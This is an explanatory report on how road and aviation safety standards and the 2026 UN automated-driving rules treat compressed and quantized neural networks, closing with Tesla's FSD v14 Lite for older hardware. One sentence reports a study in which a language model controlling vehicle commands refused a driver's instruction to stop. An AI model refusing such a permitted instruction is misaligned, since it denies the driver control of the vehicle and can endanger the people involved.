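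### The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

The scope, contents list and introduction of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), are free to read, but ISO sells the full 172-page text for 227 Swiss francs. Readers without a copy have to rely on the free parts and on papers by researchers who have used the rest.

The document describes a cycle that engineers may go through several times:

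1. Requirements: engineers assign some of the vehicle's safety requirements to the AI system and turn them into measurable limits, such as a maximum miss rate.
2. Data: they specify, collect and check the datasets.
3. Design: they choose a type of model and protective measures, such as redundancy, and train the model.
4. Verification and validation: they test the model, then the AI system around it, then that system in the vehicle, and analyse the causes of errors.
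5. Operation: they monitor the vehicles in use and periodically reassess the safety argument.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, stress that engineers must be able to trace each safety requirement to its dataset requirements and back. For a quantized detector, this traceability should cover the images used to calibrate the quantization ranges, because they affect the deployed network even if nobody trains on them.

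Skoglund and colleagues explain that if a compressed network can't meet a requirement, engineers may still be able to use it by changing the surrounding system, such as by restricting the operating conditions or adding another type of sensor. For example, a manufacturer whose detector misses too many pedestrians at night after conversion could limit the function to daylight.

None of the 15 clauses deals specifically with moving a trained model onto the vehicle's chip. The clause on operation does cover retraining and redeployment, and Abbaspour and colleagues report that a modified AI system needs re-approval before it goes back into use. A manufacturer that sends a smaller network to cars as an update would need this re-approval. If it compresses the network before the first sale, there is no earlier approval to renew, so the compression has to be examined as part of design and verification.

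### A page on compression

The most direct guidance is in an annex, which in ISO's August 2024 draft includes a section on the "target execution environment", meaning the hardware and software on which the model will run. The section has four parts: demonstrating safety in that environment, optimizing parameters and architecture (which presumably covers quantization and pruning), distillation, and "analysis for differences". All four begin on page 95 and the next annex begins on page 96, so together they take up about a page. The annex is "informative", which in ISO documents means that it contains advice, not requirements. The public contents list of the final edition gives no subheadings for this annex, so the section may have changed before publication.

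"Analysis for differences" is a sensible idea, but its value depends on which differences engineers look for. Engineers who compared only output values, for example, would have passed the INT8 driving policy that failed in the tests by Irfan and colleagues.

ISO states in the introduction that AI has too many uses in vehicles and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk. The document instead gives principles for building a safety argument for each project. This is reasonable because one conversion can leave a detector's performance almost unchanged while another nearly ruins it. But it also allows two manufacturers to set very different limits for the same kind of detector and both claim to conform.

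Related documents don't fill the gap. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts parts of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI and functional safety. The summary in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists "optimization/compression" among the measures for controlling and mitigating risk, alongside redundancy and supervision. Compression can reduce risk if it makes a detector fast enough, but an assessor also has to consider the errors it introduces. BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 for a traffic-sign detection network. The example assumes someone else deals with systematic faults in the execution platform, so it would not help a manufacturer whose compiler produces a faulty program.

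### Where ISO 26262 still applies

ISO 26262 still applies to the hardware and the conventional software around the network. The work it requires depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of the function. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the harm (S1 to S3), how often the car is in the situation (E1 to E4) and how hard it is for the people involved to prevent the harm (C1 to C3). The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals are rated QM ("quality management"), for which normal quality procedures are enough.

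If a driverless car could kill a pedestrian in everyday city traffic, the hazard scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, a total of 10. Compressing the detector doesn't change this rating, because the hazard remains the same.

For random hardware failures, ISO 26262 does suggest a numerical target, which for ASIL D is fewer than 10 dangerous failures in a billion hours. At the bit-flip rate Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues assumed, the unpruned INT8 segmentation network they tested would have about 4,750 bit flips in that time. Even if all other hardware were perfect, fewer than one in 475 of those flips could be dangerous if the system were to meet the target. The pruned network would have about 48 flips, so roughly one in five could be dangerous. Pruning can therefore help a manufacturer meet the target, although error-correcting memory would make it easier to meet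 for both networks.

ISO 26262 has no comparable number for a network that misses people while the hardware works. Its methods for checking software also fit networks badly. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research, held workshops with automotive experts in Sweden, and concluded that the standard "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). Part 6, for example, calls for inspecting the software and measuring how much of the code the tests execute. Inspecting a network's weights reveals little, and so does measuring code coverage, because a single image typically makes the network execute all its calculations.

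Code coverage would therefore not reveal damage from compression. The lidar detector that Fuengfusin and colleagues converted to INT8 could reach full coverage with one scan, even though it had become almost useless for detecting pedestrians.

Borg and colleagues wrote before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. Its annex adapting Parts 4 and 6 of ISO 26262 to machine learning addresses at least some of their criticism. Their recommendation that the car industry learn from aerospace is still good advice for the step from training to deployment.

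### Qualifying the compiler

A compiler that converts a network is a software tool, and Part 8 of ISO 26262 contains a procedure for deciding how far engineers can trust such tools. Engineers first ask whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the vehicle or prevent them from finding one. An error in a compiler that produces the deployed network clearly could do so. They then judge how likely the rest of development is to prevent or catch such an error.

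If that likelihood is high, the tool needs no qualification. If it is medium or low, engineers have to qualify the tool, for instance by running it on test cases with known results or by examining how its supplier developed it. For the highest safety levels, the standard favours systematic testing or development under a safety standard over a record of trouble-free use. The result applies only to a particular version and way of using the tool, so engineers have to revisit it after a compiler update.

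A manufacturer is more likely to catch compiler errors by comparing outputs directly than by comparing mean average precision. Suppose it runs the compiled program and an exact simulation of the same integer arithmetic on 100,000 images. A bug that corrupts one image in 1,000 would affect about 100 images. A direct comparison of the outputs would find it, but the mean average precision might hardly change. A bug that affects one image in a million would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all. A direct comparison is therefore good evidence against common errors, but an assessor shouldn't accept it alone as proof that the process would catch nearly all compiler errors.

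ISO/PAS 8800 adds a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks as well as in tools. This matters because programs that run before the compiler may prune the network, choose the calibration images or set the quantization ranges, and an error in any of them can reach the car.

A qualified compiler can still produce an unsafe network, because qualification supports only the claim that the tool does what its specification describes. If the specification calls for rounding to 256 values and the network can't tolerate that, the detector may miss pedestrians even though the tool worked correctly. The manufacturer therefore needs accuracy tests of the deployed network as well as the tool's qualification papers.

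### Gaps between the road standards

A component's safety level can lead engineers to overlook a conversion. Abbaspour and colleagues, of the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue that many developers wrongly treat a component rated QM as irrelevant to safety. In their example, a network mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers a function there that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, though the function is meant for motorways. Abbaspour and colleagues rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and gives QM. However, ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with some severity and some difficulty of control.

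The example is invented, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high, so it isn't evidence of how often the two standards disagree in practice. But it does show how easily a rating can change, since judging the situation one step more common would raise it to ASIL A. Abbaspour and colleagues' advice to apply all three ISO documents together is sound, because a manufacturer could easily regard compressing a QM component as routine software optimization.

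Their sample requirements also show how hard it is to write good limits. At least 99% of the network's classifications of whether the car is inside its operational design domain must be correct, and no more than one may be false in ten hours. The network must also produce a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counts as one classification, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in that time. A conversion could raise the number of errors from 1 to 1,800 and breach only the ten-hour limit.

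Feakins, Habli and colleagues at York and Jaguar Land Rover (2026) found a different gap in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. Car makers could traditionally follow a network from data collection to final tests. When they use a general-purpose language model from an AI company, they don't control the data or the training, and many of the usual safety measures no longer fit. The researchers ran four such models in an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle commands. Some answers took many seconds, and one model refused an instruction to stop.

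Their evidence is about language models, and 30 commands per model is a small test. But a similar problem can arise in perception if a supplier delivers a trained detector without the training images or a record of how the detector was made. The car maker could still compress the detector and test the result, but would struggle to retrain it safely or explain which rare cases the original had learned.

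### The trained model and the model that runs in aviation

Aircraft makers, like car makers, train networks on powerful computers and run them on limited onboard hardware. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) deals with this by distinguishing the trained model from the inference model, the fixed version that runs in the aircraft. In the terms used for cars, these are the original and deployed networks.

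*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) summarizes the objectives in EASA's concept papers. Applicants have to document every transformation between the trained model and the deployed one, including pruning, quantization and file format conversion, and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. The hardware and software used in operation must also match those that the applicant validated. If either changes, the applicant has to analyse which objectives the change affects, and the earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over.

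EASA also requires applicants to identify the training environment, and to qualify it if they want to use its reliability as evidence. But it prefers that they rely on that environment as little as possible and focus on the inference model. This priority is sensible for cars too, because engineers can test the fixed, deployed network directly, whereas it is difficult to show that a training program has no errors.

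If taken literally, the requirement that a transformation must not degrade behaviour would rule out most compression. Even conversion to FP16 slightly lowered the smallest YOLO12 detector's score. Applicants therefore have to state which properties must stay within limits and choose those limits themselves. EASA's objectives also call for performance tests on independent data and measurable bounds on how well a model will perform on new inputs. EASA managed MLEAP, a two-year EU-funded research project to find concrete ways of meeting its machine-learning objectives.

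Bezzecchi and colleagues work for aircraft and equipment makers, so they describe the objectives as applicants see them. The concept papers are guidance, which EASA applies to individual projects through special conditions. EASA has since moved on to a rule proposal, so the wording of the objectives may change.

The aviation industry is also writing a detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States because the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are developing it together. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, introduces the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. Engineers assess it as a single unit. For a detector, the unit would include the code that resizes the camera image and the code that converts the network's output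 into boxes. Assessing these parts together is useful after quantization, because a mismatch between the network and this code can cause errors even if each works correctly alone.

The draft treats a deployed model as software, which is qualified if and only if it is correct. An applicant therefore can't excuse a faulty INT8 program by pointing to good results from the trained model. Correctness still depends on the stated requirements, so a detector that misses 3% of objects is correct if the requirements permit that miss rate.

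ED-324 has taken longer than planned. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee still aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example applications are due in June 2027.

These aviation documents have a narrow scope. Aviation grades functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The first edition of ED-324 will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and only up to level C. EASA also does not initially accept machine learning at levels A and B, which generally cover functions whose failure could kill people. A driverless car's pedestrian detector would fall outside both limits.

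The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started at an even lower assurance level and works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation, so aviation has an agreed way to certify a fast substitute, but only where an error does little harm.

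### One INT8 conversion under both regimes

Suppose a manufacturer converts a pedestrian detector from FP32 to INT8 using 500 calibration images. The table lists what an assessor could expect in each industry. It does not account for aviation's limits on critical functions, and some of the road entries are inferences from ISO's clause titles.

| Subject | Road: ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Aviation: EASA's objectives and draft ED-324 |
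|---|---|---|
| What engineers assess | The AI system, including the model and the processing around it | The machine learning constituent as one unit |
| Record of the conversion | Design records, with compiler version and settings | Documentation of every transformation after training |
| The 500 calibration images | A dataset with its own requirements and checks | Data with documented origin, quality and suitability |
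| FP32 compared with INT8 | Analysis for differences, as advice in an annex | Evidence that conversion has not degraded behaviour |
| Tests of the INT8 program | Tests of the model, the AI system and the vehicle | Performance and robustness tests on the validated platform |
| Conversion tools | Assessment of confidence, then qualification if needed | Identification of the environment, and qualification if the applicant relies on it |
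| A new chip or compiler later | New assessment and re-approval of the modified system | Impact analysis, with no automatic transfer of approval |
| Limit on lost accuracy | None in the public text | None in the published descriptions |

The road and aviation standards involve similar work. The main difference is that comparing the two networks is an explicit objective in aviation, whereas a car maker might treat it as optional advice. A road assessor can still ask for the comparison.

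The missing limit is harder to deal with, because the same test result can pass or fail depending on the tolerance. Suppose we test both versions of the detector on the same 10,000 pedestrians, each from a separate encounter. The FP32 version misses 200. The INT8 version detects 50 of those but misses 60 others, so it misses 210 in total. The miss rate rises by (60 − 50)/10,000, or 0.10 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 50)/10,000, or 0.105 points. The 95% confidence interval is −0.11 to 0.31 points.

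If the manufacturer allows an increase of 0.5 points, the conversion passes because the whole interval is below that limit. If it allows only 0.2 points, the test can't show that the loss is small enough. An assessor should therefore insist that the manufacturer set and justify the tolerance before running the test, and should also ask to see the 60 new misses.

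## The 2026 United Nations regulation on automated driving

The road standards leave each manufacturer to decide how much accuracy a detector may lose in conversion. A law could set one limit for everyone. On 24 June 2026, governments agreed on the first worldwide rules for self-driving cars when the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), approved UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The two texts are meant to have the same technical requirements, but their legal effects are very different.

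Both texts apply to automated driving systems, which do all the driving while switched on. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), these systems start at SAE Level 3, where a person may look away from the road but must take over when prompted. Driver-assistance systems, which need the driver's constant attention, come under other rules. The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

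### Who has to follow the rules, and from when

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. Countries that apply a regulation under this agreement accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in Germany does not need to be assessed again under the same regulation in Japan. The European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom are members, but the United States and China are not.

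The GTR belongs to a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States and China. A country that votes for a GTR must put it through its own rule-making process but may decide not to adopt it. The agreement does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. The voting record in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists twelve votes in favour, including those of the United States, China and the EU. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

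The UN Regulation should enter into force on about 30 January 2027. According to a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 1958 agreement's members object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption. A member can declare that it won't apply the regulation from that date. Early reports differed on when the new rules would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month", while in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* a UNECE official expected January 2027.

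The GTR has been in the 1998 agreement's registry since 24 June 2026, but manufacturers have to follow it only in countries that have written it into national law. As of late 2026, no car can have an approval under Regulation No. 185.

### As safe as a competent and careful driver

Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech adds that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Neither requirement includes a number, so much depends on how a manufacturer turns them into testable criteria.

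Governments and industry are preparing a guidance document to help with this. One proposed amendment, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the human driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they define this driver and apply the comparison. They may combine approaches, and none is presumed better than the others.

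One approach is to compare the automated car with a model of a reference driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the reference driver takes 0.75 seconds to react. The car covers 10.4 m in that time and another 12 m while braking at 8 m/s², so it stops after about 22.5 m. If an automated car needs 0.25 seconds to process an image and apply the brakes, its detector must find the pedestrian within half a second to match the driver, which is about 12 images at 25 images a second. A quantized detector can miss the pedestrian in three of those images and still pass, but it fails if it misses the pedestrian in all 12.

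A manufacturer could instead compare its fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers. If the automated cars had 20 fewer rear-end collisions than human drivers over the same distance but hit 5 more pedestrians, they would have 15 fewer crashes overall. Pruning could therefore make a detector worse at finding pedestrians without raising the fleet's crash rate above the human average. An assessor who accepts a fleet-wide comparison should also ask for separate results for pedestrians and cyclists.

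The guidance will probably be slightly late. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum was due to consider it in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 should take effect. It explains what evidence can satisfy each requirement, including those for the safety case, but as guidance it adds no legal duties.

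### From the company audit to the crash recorder

The rules require a company to have an audited safety management system, meaning its procedures and responsibilities for finding risks and correcting mistakes throughout the product's life. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarizes vehicle-rule documents, the authority or its test laboratory must find that the company's safety policy sets out principles and objectives, acknowledges the risks of the work, describes who is responsible for safety, gives evidence of commitment and explains how the company involves its staff.

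An audit of this kind examines procedures, not the network's output. It could reveal that a software team converts networks to INT8 without telling the safety team, but it is unlikely to detect that a particular conversion made the detector miss cyclists.

Evidence about the car itself comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. UN News reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. For a compressed network, credibility depends partly on which program the simulator runs. If it runs the FP32 network on a server, a million simulated kilometres provide little evidence about the INT8 program in the car. Simulated images can also be too clean. Real low sun might push activations beyond the quantization range when simulated sun does not, so the test would miss the resulting clipping errors.

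The manufacturer brings this evidence together in a safety case. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the safety case is the core of the GTR's approach. It has to cover the entire driving task, unlike SMIRK's safety case.

After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report on its performance. Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly whether an update has made a fleet more dangerous, so manufacturers can also count warning signs such as near misses. At an October 2026 meeting, the European Commission presented research on such indicators based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision with a score of 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator ranks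 a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Suppose a fleet drives 1,000 hours a day and normally has one near miss per 1,000 hours. If a newly compressed detector raises that rate by half, the fleet will have about 45 near misses in the next 30 days, compared with 30 in the 30 days before. Chance could explain that difference. Over 60 days, the counts would be about 90 and 60, a difference much harder to attribute to chance. If the fleet instead had one fatal crash per 10 million hours, it would have one every 27 years on average.

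However, near misses are an unreliable measure of new detection errors if the car counts them itself. A car that never detects a pedestrian doesn't calculate the distance to them, so it records no near miss. The manufacturer would need a second source, such as lidar or a larger network that analyses recorded images.

The reporting rules also leave out some dangerous events. When an automated system can't continue, it should bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering association SAE, notes that the text did not require a report if the car completed this manoeuvre but stopped in an unsafe place. A segmentation network that mistook a traffic lane for the shoulder could therefore cause dangerous stops that don't appear in these reports. In July 2026, experts deferred part of this problem to the next phase of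 work, namely collisions to which the choice of stopping place might have contributed.

Cars must also carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant events. These records can help an investigator establish whether the automated system or a person was driving. To find out whether quantization caused a missed pedestrian, the investigator would also need the camera images and the exact deployed network, and would have to run the unquantized network on the same images.

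### No accuracy limit for the network

The published summaries of the rules give no maximum miss rate for a detector, no required robustness to noise or attack, and no limit on pruning or quantization. Such limits would not fit the rules' general approach. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Sidley also stresses that the GTR has no single performance metric.

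An annex to the regulation lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. An assessor could use the list to ask for test results on each type of road user before and after the network is compressed. In May 2026, the organization Sentient Futures proposed counting animals among "other road users". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the question was deferred to a later meeting.

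Artificial intelligence received little separate treatment. In *ADS* (2025), the industry associations CLEPA and OICA asked for the draft GTR's statement on the use of AI to be clarified. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether "end-to-end" systems need requirements of their own. GlobalAutoRegs explains that such a system uses a single AI model for everything from perception to driving decisions, which makes it hard to see how the system reached a decision or to find the cause of a crash.

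Compression is harder to check in an end-to-end system because there may be no separate list of detected pedestrians to compare with the original model's. The developer would have to judge the compressed model mainly by how it drives, as Irfan and colleagues did with their toy vehicle, but in far more situations.

An assessor can also struggle to know how to check a requirement. In September 2026, the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the United Kingdom asks in its paper whether to keep the assessment section, align it with the requirements, simplify it or remove it. Two competent assessors could therefore examine the same detector in different ways and both follow the regulation.

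### Changing a network after approval

If a manufacturer compresses its detector before applying for approval, the authority assesses the compressed version from the start, and the UN rules on software changes don't apply.

After approval, the manufacturer must follow UN Regulation No. 156, which requires an audited system for managing software updates. The manufacturer must record the software versions in its vehicles, confirm that each update is compatible with the vehicles receiving it, assess whether the update affects safety or any approved function, and protect updates from tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

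An RxSWIN is a software identification number that links the software in a car to a particular approval. UNECE's *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* covers the rules on these numbers in several regulations, including those on steering, emergency braking and automated lane keeping. One pedestrian detector may serve more than one of these functions, so converting it to INT8 could affect several approvals, even if the manufacturer only wanted to free up computing power for one function.

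UN documents differ on which changes to a network require new certification or approval. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that software updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. A manufacturer could argue that a quantized detector has the same function as before because it still finds pedestrians. The stricter view in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is that any new version of AI software relevant to an approval is itself subject to approval.

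The stricter view suits compression better. After Fuengfusin and colleagues converted a lidar detector to INT8, it had the same purpose but could hardly detect pedestrians any more. Whether a change is significant depends on test results, so the manufacturer has to run the tests before it can claim that an update is minor.

Under UN regulations, a manufacturer that changes an approved vehicle normally reports the change to the authority that granted the approval. The authority can decide that the approval still holds, extend it (after more tests if necessary), or require a new one. The table applies this procedure to a perception network. Its entries are inferences, and an authority could decide differently.

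| Change after approval | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Pruning, distillation or retraining | New tests and at least an extension |
| Conversion from FP16 to INT8 | New tests and at least an extension, even with unchanged training |
| New compiler version with the same weights | Comparison of outputs and timing, then an extension if the car could behave differently |
| New chip | New timing and system tests, with an extension or a new approval |
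| New confidence threshold | An extension if it affects when the car brakes |
| Update to the music player | A record that no approved function has changed |

Governments have not yet agreed on these boundaries. The work programme for the next phase includes "system updates and thresholds", and the drafting group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

The Netherlands proposed a different approach in October 2026. Companies would operate an audited AI management system covering data, model development, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would remove the need to test the AI in individual products or re-approve model updates. It would save work for manufacturers that improve their networks often. For compressed networks, the approach is safe only if the audited process requires manufacturers to test every new deployed network and examine its new errors. Otherwise,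 a manufacturer could send a damaged detector to a million cars before anyone outside the company reviews the results.

A second problem arises when one company makes the driving system and another makes the car. The United Kingdom and its approval authority have considered approving the driving system as a separate unit, which could save assessors from repeating the same work for every vehicle model. According to the British paper, however, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear. If the car maker later quantized the supplier's network to run on a cheaper chip, the approval would cover a different program from the one in the car.

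### Cybersecurity under UN Regulation No. 155

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage the risk of cyberattacks on their vehicles. They must have an audited cybersecurity management system, assess the risks for each vehicle type, including risks from suppliers, and test their protective measures. After sale, they must watch for attacks and respond to them.

A neural network's weights need as much protection as the program, because someone who can replace them can change what the car detects without altering the program. The manufacturer's risk assessment should also cover tampering that takes effect only after quantization.

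Industry groups also object to a September 2026 proposal that would require a single authority to issue both the certificates for a company's management systems and the vehicle's type approval. CLEPA, OICA and the trailer and bodywork makers' association CLCCR say this could force companies to have the same management system approved two or three times. They want authorities to be able to agree to accept each other's certificates.

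### Market entry in the EU, the United States and China

| Market | Who decides before sale | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | An approval authority | Own approval rules since 2022, with Regulation No. 185 due in January 2027 |
| United States | The manufacturer | GTR supported in the vote, federal guidance voluntary |
| China | The government | National rules based on the draft GTR, with more detail |

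Before the UN regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The Commission amended it in 2026, changing the definition of automated valet parking, among other things. The EU is bound by the UN regulations it applies, so Regulation No. 185 should give manufacturers an approval that other countries also accept.

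The United States keeps its system of self-certification, though some states, such as California, require permits. NHTSA requested comments on the draft GTR in its *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global*, partly to consider possible rules of its own. On 31 July 2026, it began updating its voluntary guidance. The proposed chapters cover safety management, safety cases, testing and improvements after deployment, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. The guidance could lead more companies to prepare a safety case, but NHTSA could not reject a car just because its safety case was weak.

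China has kept government approval. In January 2026, its representative told UNECE's working party that the national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. If those provisions include fixed perception tests, a manufacturer may have to show that its compressed detector passes them, even if its European safety case is sound. Approval under Regulation No. 185 also wouldn't be enough to sell in China, which isn't a party to the 1958 agreement.

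### Fixed limits or an assessor's judgement

Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research at Warwick, praises the flexibility of the UN approach, calling it "technology neutral and use-case agnostic" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). He expects common requirements to prevent fragmented rules, which have made extra work for developers.

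There is also a good technical argument against setting one limit for every network. Suppose a regulation allowed each detector to miss at most 2% of pedestrians. A car with a camera detector and a lidar detector that each miss 5% would be illegal, even though both would miss the same person only 0.25% of the time if their errors were independent. A car with only a camera detector that misses 1% would be legal, despite missing four times as many people. Darkness or fog can affect both sensors, so the first car's advantage would be smaller in practice, but limiting individual networks would still be a poor substitute for assessing the whole car.

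The drawback is that approval depends heavily on the assessor. For example, the INT8 conversion tested on 10,000 pedestrians would satisfy an authority with a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points but not one with a tolerance of 0.2. Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because the manufacturer needs approval only from the more lenient authority, and the stricter country has agreed to accept it.

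At the working party's January 2026 meeting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence would apply to authorities that receive approvals. The United Kingdom replied that the rules would apply only to authorities that grant approvals. It would be wasteful for every country to repeat the full assessment, but without competence rules, a receiving country may not have the experts to notice a weak argument about a compressed network.

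Governments have set up a workshop to make their interpretations of the regulation more consistent. It first met on 15 October 2026, with Canada, France and Japan as co-chairs, and can propose amendments to the drafting group. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

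The rules could leave less to the assessor's judgment without setting a limit on accuracy. They could require every manufacturer to document each conversion, test the exact deployed network and report its new errors for each type of road user. The manufacturer would still choose and justify its tolerance, but every authority would see the same kind of comparison. EASA's objectives for aircraft already call for such a comparison.

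## Tesla's compressed driving model for older cars

Regulation No. 185 will cover only systems that do all the driving. Manufacturers can release a compressed network under lighter rules if a person supervises it, as Tesla did in late June 2026 with Full Self-Driving (FSD) v14 Lite. Lite is a smaller version of the driving model in Tesla's newer cars, made for cars with the older Hardware 3 computer.

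Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system, meaning it steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. Tesla describes its network as end-to-end, so outsiders must compare Lite with the larger model mainly by how the cars drive.

Tesla sold between 3 and 4 million cars with Hardware 3 from 2019 to 2023, according to Stumpf's *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers*. Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars* reports that these cars had been stuck on FSD v12.6 since early 2025, while cars with the newer Hardware 4 moved on to v14.

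### The rollout from June to December 2026

Tesla first released Lite to its early-access group of influencers and drivers with high scores in its own safe-driving rating. Most of the later dates come from two Chinese news sites. 凤凰网 reports the general release in *特斯拉v14 Lite被指烤坏HW3老电脑！大量车主报过热罢工 有人直接烧坏* (2026) and the start in South Korea in *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (2026). IT之家 reports the Model S and Model X releases in *特斯拉向北美 HW3 版 Model S/X 推送 FSD v14.2 Lite* and *特斯拉向 HW3 英特尔芯片版老款 Model S/X 推送 FSD v14 Lite*.

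| Date in 2026 | Version | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June | v14 Lite | Early-access Model 3 and Model Y |
| 21 July | v14 Lite | General release for Model 3 and Model Y |
| August | v14.1 Lite | Model 3 and Model Y |
| By 9 September | v14 Lite | First release abroad, in South Korea |
| By 24 September | v14.2 Lite | A few Model S and Model X in North America |
| By 15 October | v14.3 Lite | Older Model S and Model X with Intel processors in North America |

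In early September, Tesla was still developing Lite for Australia and New Zealand. Electrek expected owners in Europe to get it too, because the full v14 had already launched there.

The version number isn't enough to determine what a car can do. Among cars with Intel processors running v14.3 Lite, the Model 3 and Model Y can reverse by themselves, but the Model S and Model X can't.

Tesla began sending v15 to Hardware 4 cars on 21 November. Both Chinese sites report that Tesla has confirmed that Hardware 3 can't run it, but according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), the company hasn't said whether the older cars will get it.

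### What Tesla has confirmed about the compression

The only compression method Tesla has confirmed is distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 'Lite' Release Notes* (2026), begin "Distilled the intelligence from HW4 V14 into HW3". Tesla adds that the older system, HW3, learns to handle scenarios with the larger model as its guide.

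Lite may therefore be a separately trained, unpruned network. The Australian site techAU calls it "compressed and quantized", and 凤凰网 reports that engineers compressed v14's parameters, but neither supports this with a statement from Tesla.

The evidence for quantization is better, though indirect. Tesla's engineers published the design of the Hardware 3 chip, most formally in *Compute Solution for Tesla's Full Self-Driving Computer* (Talpes, Gorti and colleagues, 2020). According to WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip*, the chip multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the results as 32-bit integers, and Tesla quantized its models before sending them to customers. Slides that Tesla presented in 2019 fit this description. They show 96 units for pooling, an operation that replaces neighbouring values with their maximum or average, with 96 bytes going in and 96 coming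 out, or one byte (8 bits) per unit.

Lite very probably does most of its calculations in INT8, since the chip's design hasn't changed. But if the larger model also uses INT8, quantization doesn't explain why Lite is smaller. Tesla hasn't said whether it quantized Lite during or after training. That choice determined whether the lidar detector that Fuengfusin and colleagues converted could still find pedestrians.

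### Fitting the model into an eighth of the bandwidth

Memory bandwidth limits how large a model Hardware 3 can run. Electrek and Stumpf put Hardware 3's bandwidth at about an eighth of Hardware 4's, and 凤凰网 puts it at about 15%. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also said an eighth at the shareholder meeting on 3 December. He blamed a bug in a part of the chip that Tesla had licensed from another company and said the difference should have been only threefold, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

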